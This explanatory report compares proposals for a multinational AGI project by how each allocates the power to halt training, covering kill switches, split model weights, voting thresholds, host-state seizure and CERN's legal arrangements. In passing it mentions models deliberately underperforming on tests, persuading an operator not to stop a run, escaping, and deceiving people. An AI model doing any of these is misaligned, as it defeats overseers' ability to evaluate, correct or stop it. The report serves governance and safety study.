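# How proposals for a multinational AGI project allocate the right to halt development

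## What a multinational AGI project is and what halting it involves

A multinational AGI project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the sponsorship and joint oversight of several governments. No such project exists, but researchers have drafted plans for one. Some are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and others on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Another plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would put all the work in one exclusive facility. The plans differ on who may order the work to stop and on how to prevent the country hosting the computers from seizing the project.

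Writers define AGI differently. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty. It defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, and do it more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. That is a higher bar than many people have in mind. A project could train a series of very powerful models before anyone agreed that it had reached AGI, and under the draft treaty an expert committee would decide whether it had, if necessary. In practice, then, disputes over halting would be about particular training runs.

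Training is a very large computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the valuable product of training because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model or train it further, and they can be copied much like any other large file. Compute is the processing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as the best existing models. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid members from carrying out any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, and the project could change this limit as methods improve.

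As a rough estimate, if one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand chips need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Governments have time to meet and argue while such a run is under way. The run also requires many chips, housed in buildings that some state's police can enter.

### Why governments might want one

One reason to build AGI jointly is that if several rich countries pool their money and chips, and ban frontier training runs outside the project, they may get far enough ahead of rivals to be able to slow down. Forethought cares most about slowing down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Being able to pause for even a few months at a time could then be very valuable. To get the lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger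 than would otherwise happen, and Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. This trade-off makes sense only if somebody in the project can order a halt. Governments also have reason to distrust one another. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if progress were fast enough, the first project to reach AGI might come to dominate every other power and become a de facto world government. If several governments control the project and one of them drifts towards authoritarian rule, the others can resist.

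*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. These are, roughly, technically capable states other than the United States and China. The paper argues that they would otherwise have little say and need the partnership to safeguard their sovereignty. Forethought's plan instead includes the United States and gives it most of the votes. Its author concedes that any joint project would bring more bureaucracy, a risk of falling behind competitors, and more people from whom a spy might steal the weights.

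### Where governments and laboratories stood in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, public debate was far more about pace and oversight than about building AGI together, and all the measures described here assume that the laboratories stay separate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading laboratories spoke out within hours of each other on 30 November. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next one, and government authority to block training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI, which Burnham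 hopes to turn into a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked member states to create a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), while the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to continue at full speed. The US government was less receptive to the laboratories' appeals, which had not led to any new law, and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The United States and China did agree to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange methods for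 testing models. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Four acts that count as a halt

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. A joint project would need such tools on a smaller scale, for its own work. In such a project, "halt" can mean at least four different acts, each of which leaves different activities running.

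The mildest way to halt development is to refuse the next training run. A board that must approve each run can vote against it, governments that fund runs one at a time can withhold the money, and a company contracted to do the training can decline to start. VandeHei and Allen report a small example from a private laboratory, Anthropic, which delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks (pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training). The board can reverse a refusal at any time, but until it does, the project loses time and its chips sit idle. Existing models keep working in the meantime, possibly on AI research, so progress may continue without a new run. Amodei's proposed wait would partly address this, because it limits what developers may do with the newest model.

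Suspending a training run already in progress requires the people operating the machines to obey an order or to decide to stop it themselves. Developers save the weights and the rest of the computation's state as they go, so a suspended run can usually resume from the last saved copy with little work lost. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. A council could base its decisions about when to suspend a run on those estimates. The saved copy is a weakness of this kind of halt, because a partly trained frontier model may already be very capable and is stored next to the chips that could finish training it.

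A kill switch is a technical mechanism that lets an authorised party shut down a datacentre or its chips even if the operators disobey. Forethought would give the leadership of every founding member access to one. Whether the shutdown is reversible depends on the design. Chips that lock until they receive a new authorisation code start again when it arrives. If the switch destroys the chips, the project has to buy replacements, which could take many months at this scale. Neither design affects copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

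Finally, the parties that hold the weights can refuse to release them. In Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt the model until two-thirds of the founders agreed. The plan says to do this "if technically feasible", and feasibility is a real concern. Chips need usable weights to run or train a model, so the parts must ordinarily come together somewhere, probably in a building in the host country. Withholding is reversible as long as the parts survive. If enough holders destroy theirs, the project can get the model back only by training it again. Withholding or destroying the parts doesn't affect the chips or any complete copy made earlier.

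A government that fears the host would therefore want some control over both the chips and the weights. If the other members can disable only the chips, the host can take the weights to another datacentre. If they can withhold only the weights, the host can still use its chips to train a new model from scratch, though slowly.

### Two dangers, and the host's own power to stop

The host state is the state where the project's computers are located. The first danger is that the host carries on alone when the other members want to stop. Suppose eight of nine members vote to suspend a run after an alarming test result, and the ninth is the host. Its government thinks the alarm is overblown, or worries about a rival abroad, and tells the operators, many of them its own citizens, to keep going. The run continues even though the vote was valid.

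The second, seizure, can happen without any disagreement about safety. The project succeeds, and the host breaks the rules by taking control of its computers, weights or staff. Forethought gives this risk as the reason for both kill switches and divided weights, and its example is the United States taking full control of the datacentres after the project has created AGI. Forethought also argues that a private company is unlikely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it, see it becoming powerful and take it over by force. The same reasoning suggests that a host government could take over a datacentre that nine governments own but it alone polices. Other states might deter the host by threatening war or threatening to cut off parts for chip-making. If the consortium already contains the whole chip supply chain, fewer outsiders can make the second threat, so much of the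 deterrence would have to come from the host's own partners.

The two dangers place different requirements on a halting mechanism. If the host carries on alone, the other members need a way to stop it quickly and without its cooperation. If the host seizes the datacentre, what it takes must remain unusable, even after months of undisturbed possession and with good engineers trying to bypass the locks. A council vote may be a good way to decide on a pause, but it does nothing to stop soldiers from taking the datacentre. Destroying every chip would defeat a seizure, though it is far too drastic for a three-week pause.

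Every host country can also stop the project, whatever the voting rules, because the datacentre depends on the local electricity grid, its building is subject to local law, and the police can keep its staff out. Legislation is a less forceful way to do so. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* sets out a scheme in which international investors would own shares in a single AGI company. The company would remain subject to the law of its home country, and if that were the United States, the US government could shut down work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards. The scheme relies on legal devices that multinational companies already use to make expropriation difficult and costly. Another proposal, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would have the United States deliberately use its power to halt development.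 Once AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the US government would pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties.

A stop by the host country is probably the easiest kind to carry out, and the other members have the least say in it. It applies only within the host's territory. Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, so an American order to cut the power would leave half of the machines running. A host would need the same police to close a site as to occupy it, so it is hard to see how a treaty could leave the host able to close a site but unable to take it over.

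### How many refusals stop the work

Suppose *n* parties each hold a vote, a key or a part of the weights, and the work can continue only if at least *m* of them consent. The work stops if at least *n* − *m* + 1 parties refuse, because at most *m* − 1 are then left to consent. A group of *n* − *m* + 1 parties is a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal prevents a decision or an operation.

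Forethought's plan has nine founding members and requires two-thirds of them, six, to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Any four members can therefore keep the weights locked by refusing, since only five would remain. Requiring all nine to agree would let any single government stop the work, while requiring only five would mean that stopping it took five. The threshold also gives some protection against seizure, because a host that holds one part of the weights would need to get five more from other founders, by agreement or theft. Losing a part has the same effect as withholding it, so the model would also stay locked if four governments lost theirs.

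All this assumes that the work stops unless enough parties consent. Under many voting rules, the work instead continues unless enough parties vote to stop it. If ending a run takes the votes of six of nine members, four members can keep it going against the wishes of the other five. Both rules require "two-thirds", so a negotiator who looked only at the fraction could give away the power to halt without noticing.

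If a blocking minority is as small as four governments, they could hold up a project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to get a bigger share of the profits, and a hostile power would need to bribe or frighten only four. The formula also gives every party equal weight. Where voting power depends on investment, as in the Intelsat for AGI plan, the blocking minority has to be calculated from investors' shares, and a single large investor may be able to block a decision alone. The formula also applies only if refusals take effect. If the host's engineers already have the decrypted weights and the power is on, the run will go on even if four founders withhold their consent.

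## A stop rule inside one international facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes a facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Leading researchers would work there under tight security, and member countries would share the benefits. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of compute outside the facility, mainly by requiring cloud-computing companies to refuse them. They would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

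A monopoly of this kind makes halting easier. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. MAGIC would have no lawful competitor, so it would lose much less by waiting. But the monopoly also makes the facility a more attractive target. Anyone who seized it would have the only advanced AI project in the world, and every country that had kept to the ban would start far behind.

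### Where the ban would begin

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which they thought appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommends the same limit and describes it as "around the size of ChatGPT".

MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ operations, meant in 2023 to block frontier development, is now low enough to catch the work of a fairly small company. Leading developers rarely publish the compute used to train their newest models, but thresholds that governments and researchers have since proposed or adopted give a sense of scale. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MAGIC's limit. Forethought's draft treaty uses a threshold of 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. A cluster of a hundred thousand chips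 that needs nearly four months for a run of that size would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

Governments could raise the limit, but the MAGIC paper argues for lowering it over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. A government adopting the plan now would have to choose between banning much ordinary AI development and letting outsiders train models well beyond those that worried the authors. The choice also affects halting, because with a limit of 10²⁷, companies could keep training models up to that size even if MAGIC stopped all its own work.

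### Two rules with opposite defaults

The MAGIC paper calls for constant oversight of the facility's training runs, with a way to abort a run if the model shows signs of dangerous capabilities. The stated reason is that a system might improve rapidly during training, so testing it afterwards would be too late.

The other provision governs the order of work. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with models about as capable as the best existing ones, then GPT-4, and try to make them easier to interpret and put firm limits on what they can do. It would move slowly on to more capable models only after it had built one that matched existing capabilities and was provably safe. If it could not prove safety, it "would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs".

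These rules lead to different decisions when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a partly trained model produces a strange test result, and the facility's experts disagree about whether it matters. The abort rule lets training continue unless someone establishes that the result is a sign of danger, while the proof rule requires the facility to stop until someone establishes that it isn't. The paper does not specify which rule applies during a training run.

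The abort rule also has a weakness that Miotti himself described in the same month, when he and Wasil criticised AI companies' promises to pause if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They argue that such promises treat a system as safe until someone shows otherwise, and work only if testers have a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each. No such list or set of tests exists. MAGIC's abort rule would depend on the same kind of test, although its staff could at least run the tests without pressure from competitors. *Safety Features* adds that models may be able to tell when they are being tested and might deliberately underperform.

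The proof rule doesn't have this problem, but at present nobody can satisfy it. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts do not know how to demonstrate that an advanced system is safe. *Safety Features* reaches a similar conclusion about models much more advanced than those of 2025, and infers that a project with a strict standard would probably have to pause. Read literally, MAGIC's rule would stop the facility before it built anything more capable than GPT-4. The rule's proponents might accept that. The member governments seem less likely to, after paying for the facility and hearing that it might find a cure for cancer.

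So there would be pressure to accept something short of proof. Miotti and Wasil give examples of partial evidence, such as a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or a finding that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They also point to nuclear regulation, where the regulator sets a numerical limit on risk. A numerical limit is easier to meet than a demand for proof, but the result depends heavily on who assesses the risk. Say the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per training run. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first would stop the run and the second would approve it. Experts on AI risk do disagree this much, so whoever appoints the assessor has a large say in whether the facility halts.

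### Who would decide

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge whether a system is safe. Their description of the facility includes no council or director to order a stop, no rule for how the members vote, and no way to appeal or overrule the decision. They also explicitly set aside the political feasibility of the ban and the legal rules for enforcing it.

The facility's own scientists are the obvious candidates to judge safety because they know the systems best, but they would be judging work they had spent years on. If member governments judged instead, they would need to know what was happening inside, and MAGIC's security would make that difficult. Researchers would work in separate compartments and sign secrecy agreements enforceable by imprisonment. The facility would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. The paper also suggests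 that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. The others might then have to vote on halting without any information about that research.

To protect against theft, MAGIC's computers would have no connection to outside networks. A member government therefore couldn't stop a training run from its own capital and would need someone in the building to do it.

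The effect of the proof requirement would depend on the voting rule. If two-thirds of members must agree that a system is safe before work continues, a minority of more than one-third can keep the facility shut. If the director certifies safety and overturning the certificate requires two-thirds of members, a minority of the same size can keep the facility running. Both arrangements are compatible with the sentence in the MAGIC paper.

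Other proposals at least separate some of these roles. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) would also confine very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory. But it suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes, so the laboratory would not have to judge its own safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a treaty proposal without a joint project, would give a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development.

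### Singapore, and whoever leans on Singapore

MAGIC relies on its location for protection against the host state. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral, secure site, and give Singapore as an example because of its technological expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. They propose no rule that would bind the host. Like any other host, Singapore's government would control the electricity supply and the police.

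Still, a small neutral host is probably less dangerous than a superpower. Singapore depends on foreign trade, and both superpowers could hurt it badly. If it tried to continue training after the members had voted to halt, it could not easily carry on alone for long, because it would need the cooperation of foreign researchers and the members could block exports of replacement chips. Seizing the weights would be quicker, since copying files doesn't take months, and the paper's security measures are aimed at spies and careless staff, not at a host government using its legal powers.

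The bigger worry is that a great power could pressure the host. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, so it has something to lose from either. After a breakthrough, one of them might demand that its own security officers guard the building, or that Singapore expel the other's scientists. Singapore could refuse, but the MAGIC plan doesn't promise it any help if it does. Its best protection would be the other superpower's objections, which would help much less if that superpower were distracted or had been bought off.

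A great power that obtained a copy of the weights might be able to leave the agreement and continue development at home. Under MAGIC, each government enforces the ban against its own cloud companies, so a large country would still have big datacentres within its borders. Members are supposed to verify one another's compliance, which might reveal what the country was doing, but someone would still have to intervene.

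The paper also mentions a variant with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This variant is meant to widen the range of research, but the paper warns that it would involve further compromises on security and control. It also looks harder to halt than a single site, because an order to stop would have to reach as many as nine laboratories, and development would continue if even one kept training.

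Dividing the work among nine laboratories could make a seizure more likely. If each laboratory were in a different country, and each host independently had a 5% chance of seizing its site, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one seizure might provoke others or deter them. However, a government that seized one laboratory would not gain a monopoly, because up to eight others would still be working under the agreement. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the greater danger is one government with unmatched AI or any government with a stolen frontier model.

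### What Miotti's later proposals add

Andrea Miotti, the corresponding author of the MAGIC paper, returned to the idea several times, and the later versions fill some of the gaps. In *Taking control*, MAGIC may develop powerful systems once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" have compelling evidence that it can do so safely. *Taking control* therefore identifies who must be convinced, but it does not specify which world leaders or what happens if they disagree with the researchers.

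Miotti and Wasil also propose a "kill switch". In their account of a national system, an official contacts the developer or the company that supplies the computers and tells them to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Unlike a device that disables chips, this works only if the company obeys. Their proposed drills are more useful. Every few months, a government would simulate an emergency and measure how long a halt took, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. A multinational project could easily adopt these drills, and a host that stalled during one would give its partners an early warning. However, Miotti and Wasil are mostly concerned with stopping companies, and they do not explain how a member government would stop MAGIC itself.

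The following month, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a draft treaty that bans systems above 10²⁴ operations and commits its parties to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency would enforce the treaty, research powerful AI and adjust the limit. It could lift the ban altogether if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency hoping to build these systems would therefore decide whether the evidence was good enough to proceed. An annual conference in Geneva would also review the limit, but the draft doesn't say whether the conference could overrule the agency.

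A member that objected to a decision would have few options. The draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, so it gives no court the power to order a halt in the meantime. It directs reports of suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against itself. The draft also requires protection for whistleblowers, whom it defines as people who report either to the state where the dangerous work is happening or to a trusted international agency. To qualify, an employee of a joint facility might therefore have to report to the host government or to their own employer.

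In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan in three phases. Countries would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions that could withstand rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. The second phase includes an international laboratory called GUARD. This sequence deals with one of MAGIC's difficulties because the ban no longer depends on a laboratory making progress, so the plan would still be on course if GUARD stopped for five years.

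The plan is also more definite about who stops a company. National regulators, partly independent of politicians, could shut down training runs or whole projects and revoke licences. In an emergency, the compute provider or the developer would shut down the model. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter objected that these firms might hesitate because shutting down would be expensive. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the off switch and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly, then noted that the plan's proposed on-chip controls might have the same purpose.

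The objection is stronger for an international laboratory. If a company hesitates to stop, its government can send in the police. At a joint facility, the host country controls the police, and it may be the party that doesn't want to stop. National regulators also need independence, which is hard to guarantee in a one-party state such as China, and the plan could hardly work without China. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* responds to the danger of a single powerful body by proposing that states have their own means of stopping it, up to unilateral intervention in extreme cases.

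### A board that can say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* specifies a stop authority in far more detail than MAGIC does. The project it describes would be run by the US government alone, which makes the task easier because one legislature could grant the authority and one set of police could enforce it.

Under this plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. The request would go to one designated person, whose only job would be to carry it out. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run. The staff member might have to justify the halt in a report within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer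 pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to extend the pause or resume training. A saboteur could misuse this power, so the plan includes a fallback in which staff could only request a pause and a specialist team would quickly review the request. This would be safer against sabotage but slower if a model were about to escape.

The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before the main stage of training, after it, before the project used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. Continuing would require a supermajority. If the teams could not make the case, the project would not take the next step. This procedure keeps MAGIC's proof rule but also specifies who judges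 the proof and requires a vote.

The plan suggests modelling appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The plan does not fix the AGI board's size or the supermajority it would need. If the board had five members and required four votes to proceed, any two could stop the project, and they would have at least four opportunities to do so for each model. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would have binding authority under an act of Congress.

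The board of technical experts would decide only whether it was safe to train a larger model or use an existing one for particular kinds of research. It would not decide how the government used AI against its rivals, or whether to open negotiations with China after a pause. This limit is meant to avoid concentrating too much power in a few people who already control the most capable model. By the plan's own account, the separation is imperfect, because fear of a competitor could affect how much risk the experts would accept.

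A narrow remit would have another advantage in a multinational project, because governments might let foreign experts decide that a training run is too dangerous even if they would never let them decide how to divide the profits. The experts would need to come from several countries, and governments would probably fight over the appointments, since any two people on a board of five could block the work. Once the board ordered a halt, someone else would have to decide how long the member countries should wait, what to tell countries outside the project, and what to do with a partly trained model. The US government makes those decisions in the American plan, but in a joint project the member countries would have to make them together, while the model remained on the host's territory.

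The American plan also lets the president order an immediate halt. Because the datacentre would have no outside connection, the president would have to act through the same designated person on site. A multinational project could let the leader of any member state, acting alone, order a run stopped. An employee in the host country would still have to carry out the order, and the host government could tell that employee to ignore it. The American plan doesn't address this problem because in that plan the host and the president are on the same side.

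## A vote of member states in a CERN-style council

MAGIC does not specify who would order a halt. The simplest answer is to let the member governments vote. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has worked that way since 1954, and several plans for joint AI development borrow its name. CERN also has written agreements with its host states, Switzerland and France, which the AI plans so far lack.

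### How CERN's Council could stop a machine

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the governing Council, regardless of how much it pays. The Convention has no rule about stopping an accelerator, so the majority required depends on how the members classify the decision. A simple majority of the states present and voting can decide ordinary scientific and technical policy. Approving a new programme, or changing the definition of an existing one, requires two-thirds of all member states, present or not.

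Suppose the Council has 24 members. More than half must attend, so 13 could meet and 7 of them could pass an ordinary resolution. A change to a programme would need 16 votes. A government that wanted to keep a machine running would therefore insist that switching it off changes the programme, because it could then block the shutdown with only eight allies. If members disagreed about which rule applied, the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice, where cases usually take years.

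Both rules also favour the states that take part in a programme. Under the ordinary rule, a state outside a programme normally has no vote on how it runs. A state that stayed out of an AI training programme because it thought the work too dangerous might have no say in stopping it. The two-thirds rule lets every member vote, but the majority must also include two-thirds of the participants. If 12 states took part, any 5 of them could keep the programme as it was.

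Members can block new work more easily than they can stop existing work. Nine of the 24 can prevent a new programme, and more than a third of those voting can reject the budget. But the Council votes on the budget only once a year, so a frontier training run of nearly four months could begin and end between votes. A member that withdraws in protest must normally stay until the end of the following financial year.

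A Director-General runs the laboratory between Council meetings. The Convention doesn't list what the Director-General may stop without asking the Council, but one Director-General, Luciano Maiani, shut down CERN's main machine in November 2000. This was LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC. Its detectors had picked up faint signs of what might have been the Higgs boson, which physicists had sought for decades, and many wanted to run LEP for another year. CERN's scientific committees were divided. Maiani closed LEP because the LHC needed its tunnel. LEP had already run past its planned closing date, so its supporters had to make the case for continuing.

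The director of an AI project could likewise stop a run much faster than a council could meet. Stopping a run that the director wants to continue would be harder. A simple majority might instruct the director to stop, but under CERN's rules, dismissing a director who ignored the instruction would take 16 of 24 votes, so nine governments could block the dismissal even if the other fifteen supported it.

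CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states must not try to influence them. In principle, these rules address the risk that operators who are citizens of the host country will obey its government instead of the council. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so its hosts have never had much to gain by breaking the rules.

### What a court could do

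A Swiss court could not order CERN to stop running a machine, even with excellent evidence of danger, unless the CERN Council or its delegate waived the organisation's immunity. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), CERN's headquarters agreement with Switzerland, protects the organisation from every form of legal process. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, a contract dispute, a Swiss court treated this immunity as absolute. CERN later negotiated a protocol to extend the protection to its other 18 member states of the time. The usual reason for such immunity is to prevent any one country's judges from running a laboratory that many countries own.

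Opponents of the LHC went to court because they feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or some other object, that would destroy the Earth. CERN's safety reviews had found no such danger. The opponents mostly sued the governments that supported CERN.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and US agencies in a federal court in Hawaii, seeking to block American participation in CERN's collider until further safety work was done. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost, too small a share for American environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner had not shown a credible threat of harm. It added that an order against the US government would not have protected him, because the United States was only an observer on the CERN Council and had no control over the collider.

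Opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order against CERN's member states. The court refused in August 2008, shortly before the first beam. A German citizen then tried to make her government use its seat on the Council, which carried one vote out of twenty, to stop the experiments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010, holding that she had to explain how the experiments could cause the disaster she feared, however large it might be.

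None of these cases delayed the LHC. They don't clearly test CERN's immunity, because the plaintiffs lost on other grounds, which were too little American involvement, the court's lack of power to grant the remedy, and too little evidence. They do show how few ways an outsider has to halt such a project. A court with authority over one member can at best change that member's vote, and a court in the host state has to respect the immunity.

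The German ruling would matter most for AI. It left the burden of proof with the person who wanted a halt, as MAGIC's abort rule does. People suing an AI project might have much better evidence than the LHC's opponents had, including warnings from the developers themselves. But if the founders copied CERN's immunity, no national court could hear that evidence. The founders could make an exception allowing one international tribunal to order a temporary halt. They would have to include it from the start, since a council that wanted to keep training would be unlikely to waive its immunity later.

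### What the host states kept for themselves

CERN's agreement with Switzerland seems to protect it well against seizure. No Swiss official may enter CERN's premises without the Director-General's consent. CERN's property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation wherever it is and whoever holds it. If Switzerland and CERN disagree about what the agreement means, either can take the dispute to a three-member tribunal, to which each appoints one member.

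Article 26 weakens all of this by leaving Switzerland free to take every useful precaution for its own security. The government can act before consulting CERN, but must then contact it as quickly as circumstances permit so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests. France kept the same right, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972), a report to the French Senate on France's agreement with CERN. In France, the protection from entry covers only buildings, fenced land and underground installations.

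France and Switzerland, CERN's host states, hold the closest thing at CERN to a right to halt operations. In September 2010 the Council received a draft safety agreement, mainly about radiation, between CERN and the two hosts. Under the draft, which CERN (2010) circulated for approval, either host could take security measures that "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The parties signed an agreement that November. It gave the hosts their first common legal basis for overseeing CERN, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), a notice from ASN, the French nuclear regulator. The draft allows the hosts only to request a suspension, but CERN would probably comply because it depends on both governments for power and road access. The other members have no similar right.

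The host also has the advantage if the partnership breaks up. Unless the members agree otherwise, the state where CERN has its seat winds up the organisation and distributes any surplus in proportion to what each member has paid. That arrangement is sensible for scientific equipment, but in an AI project it would put the host in charge of the model weights just when the partners had stopped trusting one another.

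CERN's members can accept these terms because a host state would gain little by seizing CERN. An accelerator is useless without several thousand physicists, most of whom would go home. A host that seized a frontier model would need far fewer people to run it, and might use the model to do much of their work.

### Who could stop an AI project modelled on CERN

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most complete plan that uses the CERN name. It proposes a mainly European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible founding members from outside the EU. The institution would aim to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and, in time, to work on the most advanced systems.

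A board with one representative from each member country would hold ultimate control. It would appoint the Executive Director and approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". Voting power would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority. A minority of governments could therefore block a large new training run, if everyone agreed that the run was significant. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties, but this would not help to get a run approved, because a tied vote falls short of a supermajority.

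The plan gives nobody an express power to stop a run that has already begun. The Executive Director would control daily operations and could overrule the other directors. The board would receive quarterly reports, so it would see one, perhaps two, during a run of nearly four months. A separate Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts outside the director's authority, would audit safety and advise the governments. These experts might well be the first outside management to learn of an alarming test result, but they could only make a recommendation. The Executive Director could also dismiss the Director of Security, who would share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules.

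An emergency stop would fit into this structure fairly easily. Petropoulos and colleagues want a safety framework whose requirements tighten as models pass set levels of capability, and a governance plan that creates new checks after certain events. Either document could give the expert board power to suspend a run for, say, two weeks while governments met. The founders would also need to review the misconduct rules, under which a member could lose its votes or its membership for "deliberate obstruction of CERN for AI's mission". Partners who had paid for the chips would probably see a government that blocked three runs in a row on safety grounds as obstructive.

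Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests a different order of work in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision*. Companies and countries would first build highly secure datacentres together, then combine their safety research, and only then pool their resources to train systems well beyond human intelligence. Before that last step, the companies would merge their safety policies into a joint scaling policy, with tests at agreed milestones. Experts, governments and the public would discuss how much risk to accept. His example is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe in exchange for the next level of capability.

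If the project could not meet the agreed limit in time, it could slow down for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed. Its staff and datacentres could work on useful applications in the meantime, so a pause would waste less than if they sat idle. But Brundage does not name the body that would decide whether the project had missed the limit. He proposes that higher-stakes decisions should need approval from a wider range of people, as amendments to the US constitution need ratification by the states. Three-quarters of the 50 states must ratify an amendment, so 13 can block one. A rule like that would make it hard to approve a dangerous training run, but it would make stopping the project just as hard if that also counted as a high-stakes decision.

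The plan for the bridge powers by Popa-Fabre and colleagues is the least detailed. They recommend that member states oversee the project and that its appointed leaders have operational freedom, and they want to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other joint projects. They leave most other choices to the founding governments and do not say who could order a halt.

They mainly fear falling behind. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and warn that latecomers may never catch up. They also count it as an advantage that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from wider use. The same difficulty would be a problem if the project discovered that its newest model was dangerous.

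### The member that votes for delay

A right to block can serve purposes other than safety. Brundage warns that a company or country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint project and gain time to catch up.

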